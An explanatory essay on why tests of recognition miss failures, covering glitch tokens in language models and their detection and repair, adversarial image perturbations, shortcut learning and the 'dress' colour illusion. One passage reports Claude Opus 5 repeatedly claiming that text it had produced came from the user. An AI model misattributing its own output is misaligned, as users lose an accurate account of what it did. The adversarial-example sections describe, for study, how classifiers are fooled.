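# Glitch tokens, visual illusions and the limits of simple tests of recognition

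## Recognition, and how it is usually tested

Recognition is the ability to respond correctly to instances of a kind, such as birds or a given word, in any input where they can appear. Researchers usually measure it with a simple test, in which they count correct answers on a sample of ordinary cases, such as labelled pictures to name or strings to repeat. AI systems have scored highly on such tests for more than a decade, but some of them fail on inputs that look very easy. Human vision also fails in strange ways. Two examples from machines and one from people illustrate the range of these failures.

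Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", including the leading space, and it answered "distribute". When asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it reliably answered "182" over many attempts. OpenAI appears to have patched the fault by mid-February 2023. Such strings are now called glitch tokens, and most have this effect because they were rare or absent in the text the model learned from.

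Ten years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested AlexNet, an image classifier (a system that assigns each image one label from a fixed list). They took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and changed the pixels by computed amounts, on average about 0.65 per cent of the brightness range, which is too little for a person to notice. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper an ostrich. An input deliberately altered to cause a misjudgement is called an adversarial example.

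The human case is a photograph of a dress that spread across the internet in February 2015 because viewers disagreed about its colours. The dress itself is blue and black. For *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people to describe it. Blue and black was the answer of 57 per cent, while 30 per cent said white and gold, 11 per cent said blue and brown, and the rest said something else. The researchers suspect that viewers make different assumptions about the light in the picture.

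These failures come from systems that generally do the task well. Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 entries in its vocabulary, and it repeated the vast majority. They gave the rest to ChatGPT and ended with 374 problem strings, well under 1% of the vocabulary. AlexNet was among the best classifiers of its day. When researchers pasted the dress into a scene with obvious lighting, most viewers gave the answer that the lighting predicted. The models and the viewers would probably all have passed a test of a few dozen ordinary words, photographs or garments.

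How closely the human and machine cases resemble each other is a separate question. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research in *Illusions in Humans and AI* and found illusion-like responses in some vision models. They also found a sensitivity to small pixel changes that they believe has no human counterpart. To answer either question, it helps to know what the machines learn from and what the usual test measures.

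### Training and testing a classifier

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give the standard account of how a classifier learns. Somebody first collects a large set of pictures and labels each one. The network takes in a picture as an array of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and turns it into one score per label. If the labels are "bird" and "bicycle", an untrained network might give a photograph of a robin 0.3 for "bird" and 0.7 for "bicycle". A formula then measures the error, the distance between those scores and the desired ones.

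What happens between pixels and scores depends on the network's weights, adjustable numbers that in a typical system run to hundreds of millions. For every weight, the training program computes a gradient: how much the error would rise if that weight went up by a tiny amount. It then moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

The program does this for one small batch of pictures at a time until the average error stops falling. Each label contains the right answer for a picture but no information about which features, such as beaks or wings, make it right. The program can therefore learn to use any feature of the pictures that lowers the error.

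The task is difficult because two images of the same thing can differ more in their pixels than images of two different things. LeCun and colleagues point out that photographs of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog, in different poses and places can differ greatly, while photographs of a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds can be nearly alike. A useful classifier has to ignore large differences in pose and background and respond to the small differences between the dog and the wolf.

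Researchers check this with a held-out test. They divide the labelled pictures at random before training, train the system on one part, and then count its correct answers on the other. This catches a system that has only memorised its training pictures, which would do well on the first part and badly on the second. One small network that Szegedy and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits made no errors on its training images and erred on only 1.64 per cent of the held-out ones, so it had clearly learned something that carried over to new digits. Yet they could reduce its accuracy on the training images to zero by adding small, computed distortions.

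### Tokens, embeddings and the next word

A language model learns in much the same way, but from text instead of pictures. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, chunks that the model reads as single units. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, the post that announced the strange strings, described tokens as roughly word-sized. Many are whole words with the space in front of them, and others are fragments, such as "ignty" from "sovereignty". All the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*).

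Each token has an index number, which for " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 43453. The model uses the index to look up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token (768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2). Training adjusts the embeddings along with the model's other weights, and tokens with related meanings tend to end up with similar embeddings. A person can repeat an unfamiliar word by copying it letter by letter, but a model that receives a whole string as one token doesn't receive its letters. To repeat the string, the model must get back to the right vocabulary entry from the embedding alone.

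This kind of training needs no hand-written labels because the text supplies them. The model reads a passage and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. The token that actually comes next is the correct answer, and training computes the error and adjusts the weights as it does for pictures. In effect, the model is a classifier with 50,257 labels. Researchers can also test it by measuring how well it predicts held-out text, which was not used in training. This measure is an average over every token occurrence in the text, so a token that almost never occurs has almost no effect on it.

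### Inside and outside the training distribution

Each possible input has some chance of turning up among the training examples, and these chances make up the training distribution. A held-out test measures performance on that same distribution, because the pictures are split at random into training and test sets. An input is out of distribution when it is so unlike the training inputs that training did little or nothing to constrain the response.

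*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that label cows correctly on grassland but fail when the cow stands somewhere unusual, such as a beach. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a classifier can reduce its error by detecting grass. It can also pass the held-out test this way, because the test pictures are split at random from the same collection and most of their cows stand on grass too. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on data from the training source but fails elsewhere.

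The researchers showed the test's limits with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore use at least three rules to tell them apart, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position, and each would score well on held-out pictures. It had learned to use position, which the researchers discovered only when they moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position.

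Even without a misleading background, training examples cover very little of the space of possible inputs. The handwritten digits mentioned above are pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 different pictures, against 60,000 for training. Almost all of the others are meaningless static, so it doesn't matter how a classifier labels them. Its mistakes matter on pictures that a person can read easily but that the training source would hardly ever produce. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that a network that goes wrong in the gaps between examples "is doing exactly what it's designed to do", because training rewards good performance on the distribution of the examples, and there are big gaps around every one.

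### Three things "it recognises birds" can mean

Specialists in educational testing have long worried about the gap between a score and what people infer from it. They discuss this in terms of validity, which *BenchBrowser* (2026) defines for AI tests as the degree to which performance on the test reflects true competence in the ability of interest. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) presents its scores as evidence of performance but does not claim that they show competence. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) gives a reason for such caution that also applies to the cow example: a classifier can reach high accuracy by using features that correlate with the label in the training data for unrelated reasons.

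Whether a test is valid depends on the claim it is meant to support. For a bird recogniser, the claim might be that it gives right answers in ordinary cases, that it does so in all cases, or that it does so for the same reasons as a person.

**Ordinary cases.** The held-out test addresses this claim directly. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, chose the task of telling birds from bicycles partly because classifiers could already reach perfect accuracy on held-out pictures. Such a score is an average in which each kind of picture counts as often as it appears, and it depends heavily on who chose the pictures and what kind they are. Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026), in *RealBirdID*, collected 31,885 clear photographs of 3,442 species and asked models to name the species, a far harder task than spotting a bird. GPT-5 named the right species 10.4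 per cent of the time and the right genus, or group of closely related species, 45.6 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another leading model of 2025, scored 12.7 and 52.8 per cent.

Lawrence and colleagues also gathered 3,253 bird photographs from which the species cannbe determined, for instance because the candidates differ mainly in their song. The right response to these photographs is to decline to name a species. Across the systems they tested, confidence was barely better than chance at separating them from the clear ones. Most tests of bird recognition contain no such photographs, so they cannot reveal this weakness.

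One mislabelled picture is enough to refute the claim that a recogniser is always right, and Brown and colleagues designed a contest around that fact. Defenders submit a classifier that can answer "bird" or "bicycle", or decline to answer. Attackers, who have full access to its workings, look for any picture that it labels wrongly and that a panel of people unanimously judges to be a plain bird or a plain bicycle. One confident mistake breaks the classifier. It must also answer on at least 80 per cent of a set of clean pictures, so that it cannot win by declining every picture. The main prize goes to the first defence that remains unbroken for 90 days.

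Testing a recogniser on ordinary pictures, however many, cannot replace testing it on an attacker's pictures. If it gets 3,000 randomly drawn pictures right, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it errs on fewer than about one in a thousand pictures from the same source. That estimate does not cover an attacker's pictures, which are not drawn from that source. At the reading group for which Shalizi wrote his notes, Martin Azizyan observed that a classifier could in principle be wrong at points arbitrarily close to every picture without any effect on its expected error, because a random draw would never land on those points. Nobody there had shown that real networks are like this, but the observation explains how a classifier can have near-perfect accuracy and still be made to label every photograph an ostrich.

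Researchers have to vary the pictures to test whether a system recognises things for the same reasons as a person, because the answers alone don't show what they depend on. A common tool is Waterbirds, which *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes. It consists of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land, with both kinds of bird on both backgrounds, making four groups. If 95 per cent of the birds have the matching background, a system that uses only the background scores 95 per cent overall and zero on both mismatched groups. Researchers therefore report accuracy on the group where the system does worst.

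Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, write that widely used vision-language models such as CLIP, which link pictures with text, can still be misled by the background in this way. Their own method uses synthetic pictures to separate the bird from its surroundings, and it was the first to exceed 90 per cent accuracy on the worst group when every training bird had the matching background. This is good evidence that the background no longer decides the answer, but it doesn't show what does. The system might rely on a patch of plumage texture where a birdwatcher would use the shape of the bill.

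People also use context. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, though the absence of those surroundings affects their answers much less than a classifier's. They add that human reasons are not always the goal, because in medicine the aim may be to do better than a person. A machine that judged colour exactly as people do would have to be able to call a blue and black dress white and gold. A contest run under Brown and colleagues' rules would not penalise that mistake, because the judges would disagree about the photograph and the organisers would exclude it.

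## Glitch tokens: strings a language model cannot read

Glitch tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" exist because developers often build a model's vocabulary from one body of text and then train the model on another, where some of the tokens almost never appear.

### How a vocabulary gets tokens that the model never learns

Most language models get their vocabulary from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, the smallest units of stored text (an English letter takes one byte, a Chinese character usually three). A program counts how often each pair of adjacent units occurs in a sample of text and merges the most frequent pair into a new unit. It then repeats the count with the new unit included and makes the next merge. "t" and "h" might become "th", and "th" and "e" might later become "the". OpenAI made 50,000 merges for GPT-2. The resulting units, the 256 possible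 bytes and a marker for the end of a text make up its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

The tokenizer later applies the same merges, in the same order, to whatever text it receives. Every unit stays in the vocabulary, even if it was only a step towards a longer one.

The username TheNitromeFan shows how merging leaves useless entries behind. GPT-2's token numbers follow the order of the merges. One merge joined " The" and "Nitrome" into " TheNitrome", number 42089, and the next added "Fan" to make " TheNitromeFan", number 42090. Each merge joins the most frequent pair left, so " TheNitrome" followed by "Fan" must have been almost as frequent as " TheNitrome" itself. Nearly every " TheNitrome" in the sample must therefore have been part of the username. Once the username had its own token, the tokenizer almost never used " TheNitrome", but the entry stayed in the vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp*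 (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found leftovers of this kind in many vocabularies.

The full username was common enough in the sample to get its own token, so its trouble must have another cause. *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* noted that many of the strange strings looked like pieces of online shops' internal code, Reddit threads or game logs, and suggested that OpenAI may have left such material out of the more carefully chosen text on which it trained the models. Land and Bartolo could trace some odd tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, because its developers had published the text behind its vocabulary. A single document can be enough to put a string into the vocabulary. Several long tokens came from one document that repeated a nonsense word to illustrate the maximum length of variable names in Java, and others came from a single file of solutions to a Wordle game.

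Training starts from embeddings filled with small random numbers. If a token never appears in the training text, its embedding has no influence on the predictions, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't change. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and so moves the unused embedding towards zero. Either way, when a user types the string, the model receives numbers that training never connected with any letters or meaning.

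The oddness of glitch tokens does not explain why models fail to repeat them. Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models a few examples of strings being repeated, then gave them a new string to repeat. GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, repeated all 100 English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. This is probably because the tokenizer splits a nonsense string into short pieces that the model has seen many times, but keeps a glitch token whole.

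### The discovery, and what the models said

Rumbelow and Watkins found the faulty tokens by accident while studying how GPT models arrange their vocabulary. They used k-means, a standard method, to sort the embeddings into clusters of close neighbours. Most clusters grouped related words. But when the researchers looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, the same few odd strings kept coming up, and these usually did not belong to the cluster.

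The first explanation was that these tokens' embeddings lay close to the average of all the embeddings. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 units from the average, while the mean distance for all tokens is 1.003. Rumbelow and Watkins later suggested that the embeddings might have stayed near their starting values. That would also explain why the pattern varies between models. In the largest GPT-2 model, the glitch tokens are among the farthest from the average, and the nearest are common words such as " It" and " That".

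In their test of the whole vocabulary, ChatGPT could not properly repeat 374 strings. *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* divides these into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The second group are mostly word fragments that seldom appear alone. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics", which suggests that the model had learned the fragments well and filled in the words they usually belong to.

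The truly weird tokens produced stranger replies, especially from an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. Sometimes it replied that it couldn't hear the user or wasn't allowed to say the word. It also gave different words, such as "Dragons" for " Skydragon", so the embedding evidently held a little of the token's meaning. Other replies spelled out unrelated words letter by letter, named other glitch tokens, or insulted the user. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", it replied "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

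That last result was also odd because the researchers had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. The model should therefore have always picked the highest-scoring next token and given the same reply each time. The researchers guessed that several tokens had almost equal scores and that rounding errors decided between them.

Rarity in training explains most of these tokens, but perhaps not all. In OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, "cffffcc" (part of a colour code from the game World of Warcraft) never occurs, which fits this explanation. But ".[", which is also on the 2023 list, occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files. OpenAI's original text may have differed from the reconstruction, or ".[" may fail for some other reason.

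Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, made the first systematic classification. They asked seven models, including GPT-4, to repeat tokens, spell them and count their characters, and collected 7,895 glitch tokens, which they sorted into five types by form:

- common words run together, such as "ByPrimaryKey"
- letters that form no word, such as " davidjl"
- punctuation and other symbols only
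- letters mixed with symbols, such as "\GeneratedValue"
- strings with characters outside the basic English set, such as "réalis"

They also sorted the faulty replies into misspellings, statements that the model could not do the task, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question, and random characters. A few of the cases don't look like failures to read. For example, GPT-4 declined to repeat the word "retard", probably because it is insulting.

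The types of glitch token vary with the vocabulary. Strings of symbols made up 48 per cent of GPT-4's glitch tokens, while strings with non-English characters made up 46 per cent of those in the smaller Llama 2 chat model. But a token can be a glitch token in one model and not in another with the same vocabulary. The two Llama 2 chat models that Li and colleagues tested share a vocabulary, and only about a third of their glitch tokens overlapped.

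### Why a model may be unable to write a token

Reading a token and writing it are separate steps, and the position of the embeddings suggests why writing can fail too. To choose the next token, a GPT model computes a list of numbers, h, that summarises the text so far. It then multiplies each number in h by the corresponding number in a token's embedding, e, and adds up the results to get that token's score, the dot product h·e.

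Suppose that the embedding e₀ of some token lies inside the cloud formed by the others. It is then a weighted average of other embeddings:

e₀ = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₙeₙ

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying both sides by h gives

h·e₀ = a₁(h·e₁) + a₂(h·e₂) + … + aₙ(h·eₙ)

So the token's score is the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If the token's embedding lies halfway between those of two tokens that score 2 and 6, it scores 4, which is lower than the second token's score. Some other token always scores at least as high, whatever the text, so at temperature zero the model will practically never write this one.

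A later experiment tested whether glitch tokens lie inside the cloud by trying 3 million random values of h on GPT-J's embeddings. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never scored highest, including 85 of the 133 truly weird ones. When the experimenter replaced the embeddings with random ones, every token scored highest at least 16 times, so chance cannot explain the result. It would also make sense for training to put unused tokens inside the cloud, where they never score highest, because they are never the right answer.

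Still, the experiment does not prove that GPT-J cannot write these tokens. The 510 included most of the single letters, digits and punctuation marks, which GPT-J can certainly write. The argument also depends on a model using the same embeddings for reading and for scoring. GPT-2 does, but Land and Bartolo list GPT-J as having two separate sets. The position inside the cloud cannot be the whole explanation either, because in the largest GPT-2 model the glitch tokens lie far from the average. That model did better at repeating them, but still succeeded on only 43 of 85.

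### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Training leaves traces in a model's embeddings, and Land and Bartolo used two main indicators based on these traces to find under-trained tokens without prompting the model about each one.

The first is the norm of a token's input embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Unused embeddings stay small or shrink towards zero, so a very small norm suggests that the token was rare in training. This works for models that have separate input and output embeddings.

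When the two sets are the same, the norm is less useful, because even an unused token's embedding moves. At every training step the program lowers the scores of all the tokens that did not come next. A token that never comes next is pushed the same way every time, so unused tokens end up pointing in a similar direction. To find that direction, Land and Bartolo took some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later, and averaged their embeddings to get a reference u. They then computed each token's cosine distance from it:

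cosine distance = 1 − (e·u) / (|e| × |u|)

Here |e| and |u| are the norms of e and u. The distance is 0 if the embedding e points in the same direction as u and 1 if they are at right angles. The tokens with distances closest to 0 are the suspected glitch tokens.

An indicator only ranks tokens, so the researchers tested the most suspicious 2 per cent. They wrote repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token almost certain to come next, and confirmed a token as bad only if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent on every prompt. For OLMo, an open model whose developers supplied counts of every token in the training text, the indicators closely tracked those counts. Testing all 49,575 suitable OLMo tokens confirmed 191 as bad, and 175 of these were among the 993 most suspicious.

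The results support the explanation that glitch tokens come from a mismatch between two bodies of text:

| Model | Source of its vocabulary | Suspects confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

The clearest comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Both were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and their vocabularies are almost the same size. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary, while the developers of GPT-NeoX built a new one from the Pile, and GPT-NeoX has a twentieth as many confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo, which uses the GPT-NeoX vocabulary but was trained on different text, has more of them than GPT-NeoX. The models also differ in other ways, such as size, but this pattern is what a mismatch between vocabulary and training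 text would produce. " SolidGoldMagikarp" also fits the pattern, since Land and Bartolo confirmed it for GPT-J and Phi-2 but not for GPT-2.

### How many glitch tokens there are depends on the test

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 per cent of a model's vocabulary as glitch tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported far higher rates in *GlitchPatch*. They asked ten open models to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and counted it as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. The rate ranged from 11.9 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, a recent Chinese model, to 19.5 per cent for a version of Mistral-7B.

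These figures do not mean that the problem has grown more than tenfold since 2024. Two closely related models with the same vocabulary, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, show how much the definition matters:

| Test | A token counts if the model | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | gives it under 1% probability in every prompt | 556 | 0.4% |
| Tang and colleagues, strictest count | fails to repeat it | 11,733 | 9.1% |
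| Tang and colleagues, middle count | fails to repeat or spell it | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| Tang and colleagues, main count | fails any of the three tasks | 22,026 | 17.2% |

For all ten models, repetition alone gives rates between 6.8 and 9.6 per cent. Dropping the spelling and counting tasks therefore removes almost half of the flagged tokens but leaves most of the gap. Much of the remaining gap comes from the definition of a failed repetition. If a model gives the right token a 40 per cent chance and a wrong one 45 per cent, it will write the wrong one and fail the repetition task, but the token is far from failing by Land and Bartolo's standard. Land and Bartolo also left out tokens that contain only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer can never produce from ordinary text.

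A single repetition prompt can give a high count. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B to repeat 31,771 tokens and counted 4,743 failures, or 15 per cent. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20 tokens for Llama 2 7B.

The broader tests probably catch many tokens that the model has seen often. The tokens that Li and colleagues flagged made up between 2 and 3.4 per cent of all tokens, on average, in three widely used collections of chatbot instructions and conversations. Strings that common are unlikely to have been missing from the training text. The number of failures also depends on the model's size. In the *GlitchPatch* tests, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70B version on 15,878, although they share a vocabulary.

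Counting characters is a particularly doubtful test for faulty tokens, because the model never receives a token's letters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80 per cent of each vocabulary passes the counting task, so the failures are not just a general inability to count. That is fair, but it does not show that under-training causes them. The lower counts of glitch tokens are the better estimate of how many tokens a model has barely learned, while the higher counts better estimate how often it mishandles a token for any reason.

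### Repairing them

If a bad embedding causes the failure, the model should do better when the same string is split into several tokens with good embeddings. Tang and colleagues first tried the simplest method, deleting the merges that create glitch tokens so that the tokenizer stops one step earlier. This fixed 37 per cent of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke so many normal tokens that the overall failure rate rose. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without that token, it splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails on a word it used to handle.

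The GlitchPatch method leaves the tokenizer unchanged. After the text is tokenized, a program replaces each known glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same string. "Infrastructure" has its own token, so the program leaves it alone and replaces "rastructure" only where it appears as a separate token.

There may be many ways to split a string, and none is best for every token. The researchers therefore tested up to eight promising splits for each glitch token with twelve prompts and scored each split as follows:

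score = (failures fixed / 12) − 2 × (successes broken / original successes) − 0.02 × (tokens added / 8)

Suppose a glitch token originally passes 4 of the 12 prompts. A split that fixes 7 of the 8 failures, breaks one of the 4 successes and adds two tokens scores 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.005, or about 0.08, just above the minimum of 0.05. If it broke two successes, the score would be negative and the program would reject it. The best split must also pass several separate checks before it goes into the table of replacements.

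On average, GlitchPatch fixed 85.1 per cent of the glitch tokens in the ten models and cut the failure rate from 14.9 to 2.3 per cent. It cannot break a normal token on its own, since it never replaces one. Shorter tokens might make spelling and counting easier for any string, which would inflate this result. But when the researchers counted only the tokens that failed repetition, GlitchPatch still fixed 82.2 per cent. Cutting everything into single characters fixed only about half of the glitch tokens in the three models where they tried it. The models seem to need pieces that appeared often in their training data.

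This is good evidence that many of the failures come from the token and not from the string. Splitting the strings differently also raised five models' accuracy in answering questions, copying text and completing code that contained glitch tokens, from 45.2 to 67.8 per cent. However, about 5 per cent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no alternative split, because they are single bytes or other very short units.

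Earlier repairs change the model's internal workings. GlitchProber corrects unusual activity inside the network while it runs, and GlitchEdit blends the faulty embedding with those of normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component that switches on only when a glitch token appears in the input. Fan and colleagues reported that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.9 per cent of the tokens that five older models had failed to repeat. On Tang and colleagues' ten models, it repaired 70.7 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent for GlitchEdit and 24.6 per cent for GlitchProber. Fan and colleagues' figure may be higher partly because they trained the component on the same tokens, and with the same prompt wording, that they had used to find the faults.

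### Closed models

Outsiders cannot inspect the embeddings of models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but they can guess which tokens to try. In 2024 Land and Bartolo based their guesses on open models that shared OpenAI's vocabulary. Strings such as " ForCanBeConverted", which those models had failed to handle, also caused errors in every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o. The models either gave a wrong string and then could not tell it from the right one, or repeated themselves endlessly. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with new glitch tokens, including phrases apparently taken from Chinese advertisements for lottery apps.

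For Anthropic's Claude 2.1, the researchers looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, as " TheNitrome" is in the username, and confirmed that some of them caused trouble. None of these strings caused trouble for the Claude 3 models, which seem to have a different vocabulary. A new vocabulary removes the known glitch tokens but can introduce others that nobody has found yet.

The problem clearly persists in the open models of 2026. Tang and colleagues also name the closed models GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as current examples, but the evidence they cite for these is much weaker than their own tests. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about a reply that repeated itself endlessly. Glitch tokens can cause such repetition, but so can other faults. Their source for Claude Opus 5 describes a different kind of failure.

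### A strange prompt without a faulty token

In late July 2026, users found that a message such as "see the below", followed by a dash and nothing else, could draw strange replies from Claude Opus 5. The replies included stories, mathematical proofs and text that looked as though a user had written it. Hruss, who described the replies in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), at first thought that Claude was showing other people's messages. When Hruss asked Claude why it had written such a reply, it consistently answered that the text had come from the user.

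Hruss now thinks that Claude treats the message as unfinished and continues it, as a base model would. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to be an assistant. Nicholls (2026) reached a similar view in *What Claude Saw Below* after producing several hundred replies. Many contained details of Nicholls's life and work that Claude had saved from earlier conversations and could not have got from other users' messages. One reply was a short biography of Nicholls's late father, much of which Claude may have learned in training. Even the replies in a user's voice were full of Claude's favourite phrases, such as "load-bearing". Nicholls cannot rule out leaked data but considers it extremely unlikely.

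The behaviour is inconsistent. One commenter on Hruss's post reproduced it about 70 per cent of the time. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through the API. It also affects the previous model, Opus 4.8. Nicholls has not been able to trigger it reliably in Opus 5 since August 2, so Anthropic may have fixed it, but the company had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote.

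This effect seems to come from how Claude interprets a message that stops too soon, rather than from a glitch token. The words "see", "the" and "below" are among the most common in English, and Claude clearly reads them, since it replied with a proof when Hruss wrote "see the math proof below". The effect also doesn't depend on one particular string. Other endings that suggest more text to come, such as the marks that introduce a heading, can set it off too. With " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT failed even when the sentence around the token changed, because the fault was in the token. Splitting Claude's input into smaller pieces, as GlitchPatch does, would still leave the message unfinished.

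## The dress: one photograph, two stable colours

People can look at the dress on the same monitor at the same time and still disagree about its colours, as Jonauskaite et al. (2018) point out. They all receive the same light, so the difference must lie in the viewers. According to *Blue-Black or White-Gold?*, a study of the early stages of vision, the prevailing explanation involves colour constancy. This is the ability to see a surface as roughly the same colour under different lights, which requires the visual system to discount the colour of the light. For example, white paper still looks white under a yellow lamp, although it reflects yellowish light.

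### Why the light at the eye cannot settle a colour

A surface reflects only part of the light that falls on it. The size of that part, its reflectance, differs between colours. A lemon looks yellow because it reflects most of the red and green light and little of the blue. Dividing light into red, green and blue channels, as a camera does, gives a rough rule for each channel:

light reaching the eye = reflectance × illumination

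The eye receives only the product of the illumination and the surface's reflectance, so the visual system has to estimate the illumination and divide by it to work out the surface's colour.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that estimate. Suppose that a pixel of the dress's cloth has the values 0.50 for red, 0.55 for green and 0.75 for blue, which on its own is a pale blue. A pixel of the lace has 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, which is brown. One viewer assumes dim, bluish light with the values (0.67, 0.73, 1.00). Another assumes bright, yellowish light with the values (2.0, 1.8, 1.2). Dividing each pixel by each light gives these reflectances:

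| Material | Pixel | Reflectance if the light is dim and bluish | Reflectance if the light is bright and yellowish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth | (0.50, 0.55, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), near-white | (0.25, 0.31, 0.63), blue |
| Lace | (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) | (0.67, 0.48, 0.20), gold | (0.23, 0.19, 0.17), near-black |

Both viewers' answers fit the photograph, because multiplying each surface colour by the light that viewer assumes gives the original pixel. Looking at more of the picture doesn't by itself settle which answer is right. With n surfaces under one light, the eye has 3n measurements but must find 3n reflectances and three illumination values, so it is always three measurements short.

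People normally use clues about the light to work out an object's colour. *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model*, which compares a neural network with people, tests three such clues: the colours right next to the object, the brightest region of the scene and the scene's average colour. For instance, if the brightest region is a white surface, its colour is the colour of the light. An American University explanation of the dress adds highlights and cast shadows.

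Even with such clues, the degree of constancy varies. *Human color constancy in cast shadows* reports a moderate amount among people who mostly did not know the purpose of the experiment. It fell almost to zero when the researchers left out the practice trials and sent people out of the room while the light changed. Virtanen, Olkkonen and Saarela (2025) write in *The effect of illumination cues on color constancy* that it is still unclear how the visual system separates the light from the surface.

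### Why this photograph is ambiguous

Cecilia Bleasdale took the photograph with her phone in an English shop on a February afternoon, as dusk fell. Wallisch (2017) argues in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* that the upper part of the picture suggests daylight and the lower part artificial light. The picture also contains no skin or white object that would reveal the colour of the light.

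Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017) point out in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"* that the background seems to be in yellow light, but the dress may not be in the same light. If it is, it looks different from the background because the cloth is blue. If the dress is in shade, the shade could explain the difference.

The camera probably added to the confusion. *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress* (Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner, 2017) cites measurements showing that a real copy of the dress was much darker than the one in the photograph, and that its lace was black, not brown. The phone's automatic colour correction could have turned the lace brown.

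The colours in the photograph are also colours that daylight can have. Daylight ranges from blue to a reddish yellow, and Witzel and colleagues found that the colours of the cloth and lace vary in nearly the same direction. A single line through colour space accounts for 86 per cent of their variation. The blue of the cloth could therefore come from dye or from the sky. Witzel and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karl Gegenfurtner's group shifted all the hues in the photograph away from the daylight range. Viewers then agreed about the colours, and after one such shift they all saw the cloth as pink or close to pink.

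The disagreement depends partly on seeing the picture as a scene, not only on its colours. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, compared 24 people who saw white and gold with 24 who saw blue and black. When they scrambled the image, which removed much of the information about the lighting, the difference between the groups shrank significantly.

### How viewers divided

The original post offered only two answers. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues let people describe the colours in their own words, and the split still appeared, even among the 313 who had never seen the picture. To rule out differences between screens, the researchers also tested 53 people on one calibrated display in a windowless room, and these people disagreed too. When 28 of them came back three to five days later, only three gave a different description. But 45 per cent of the people who had already seen the picture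 said its colours had changed for them at some point.

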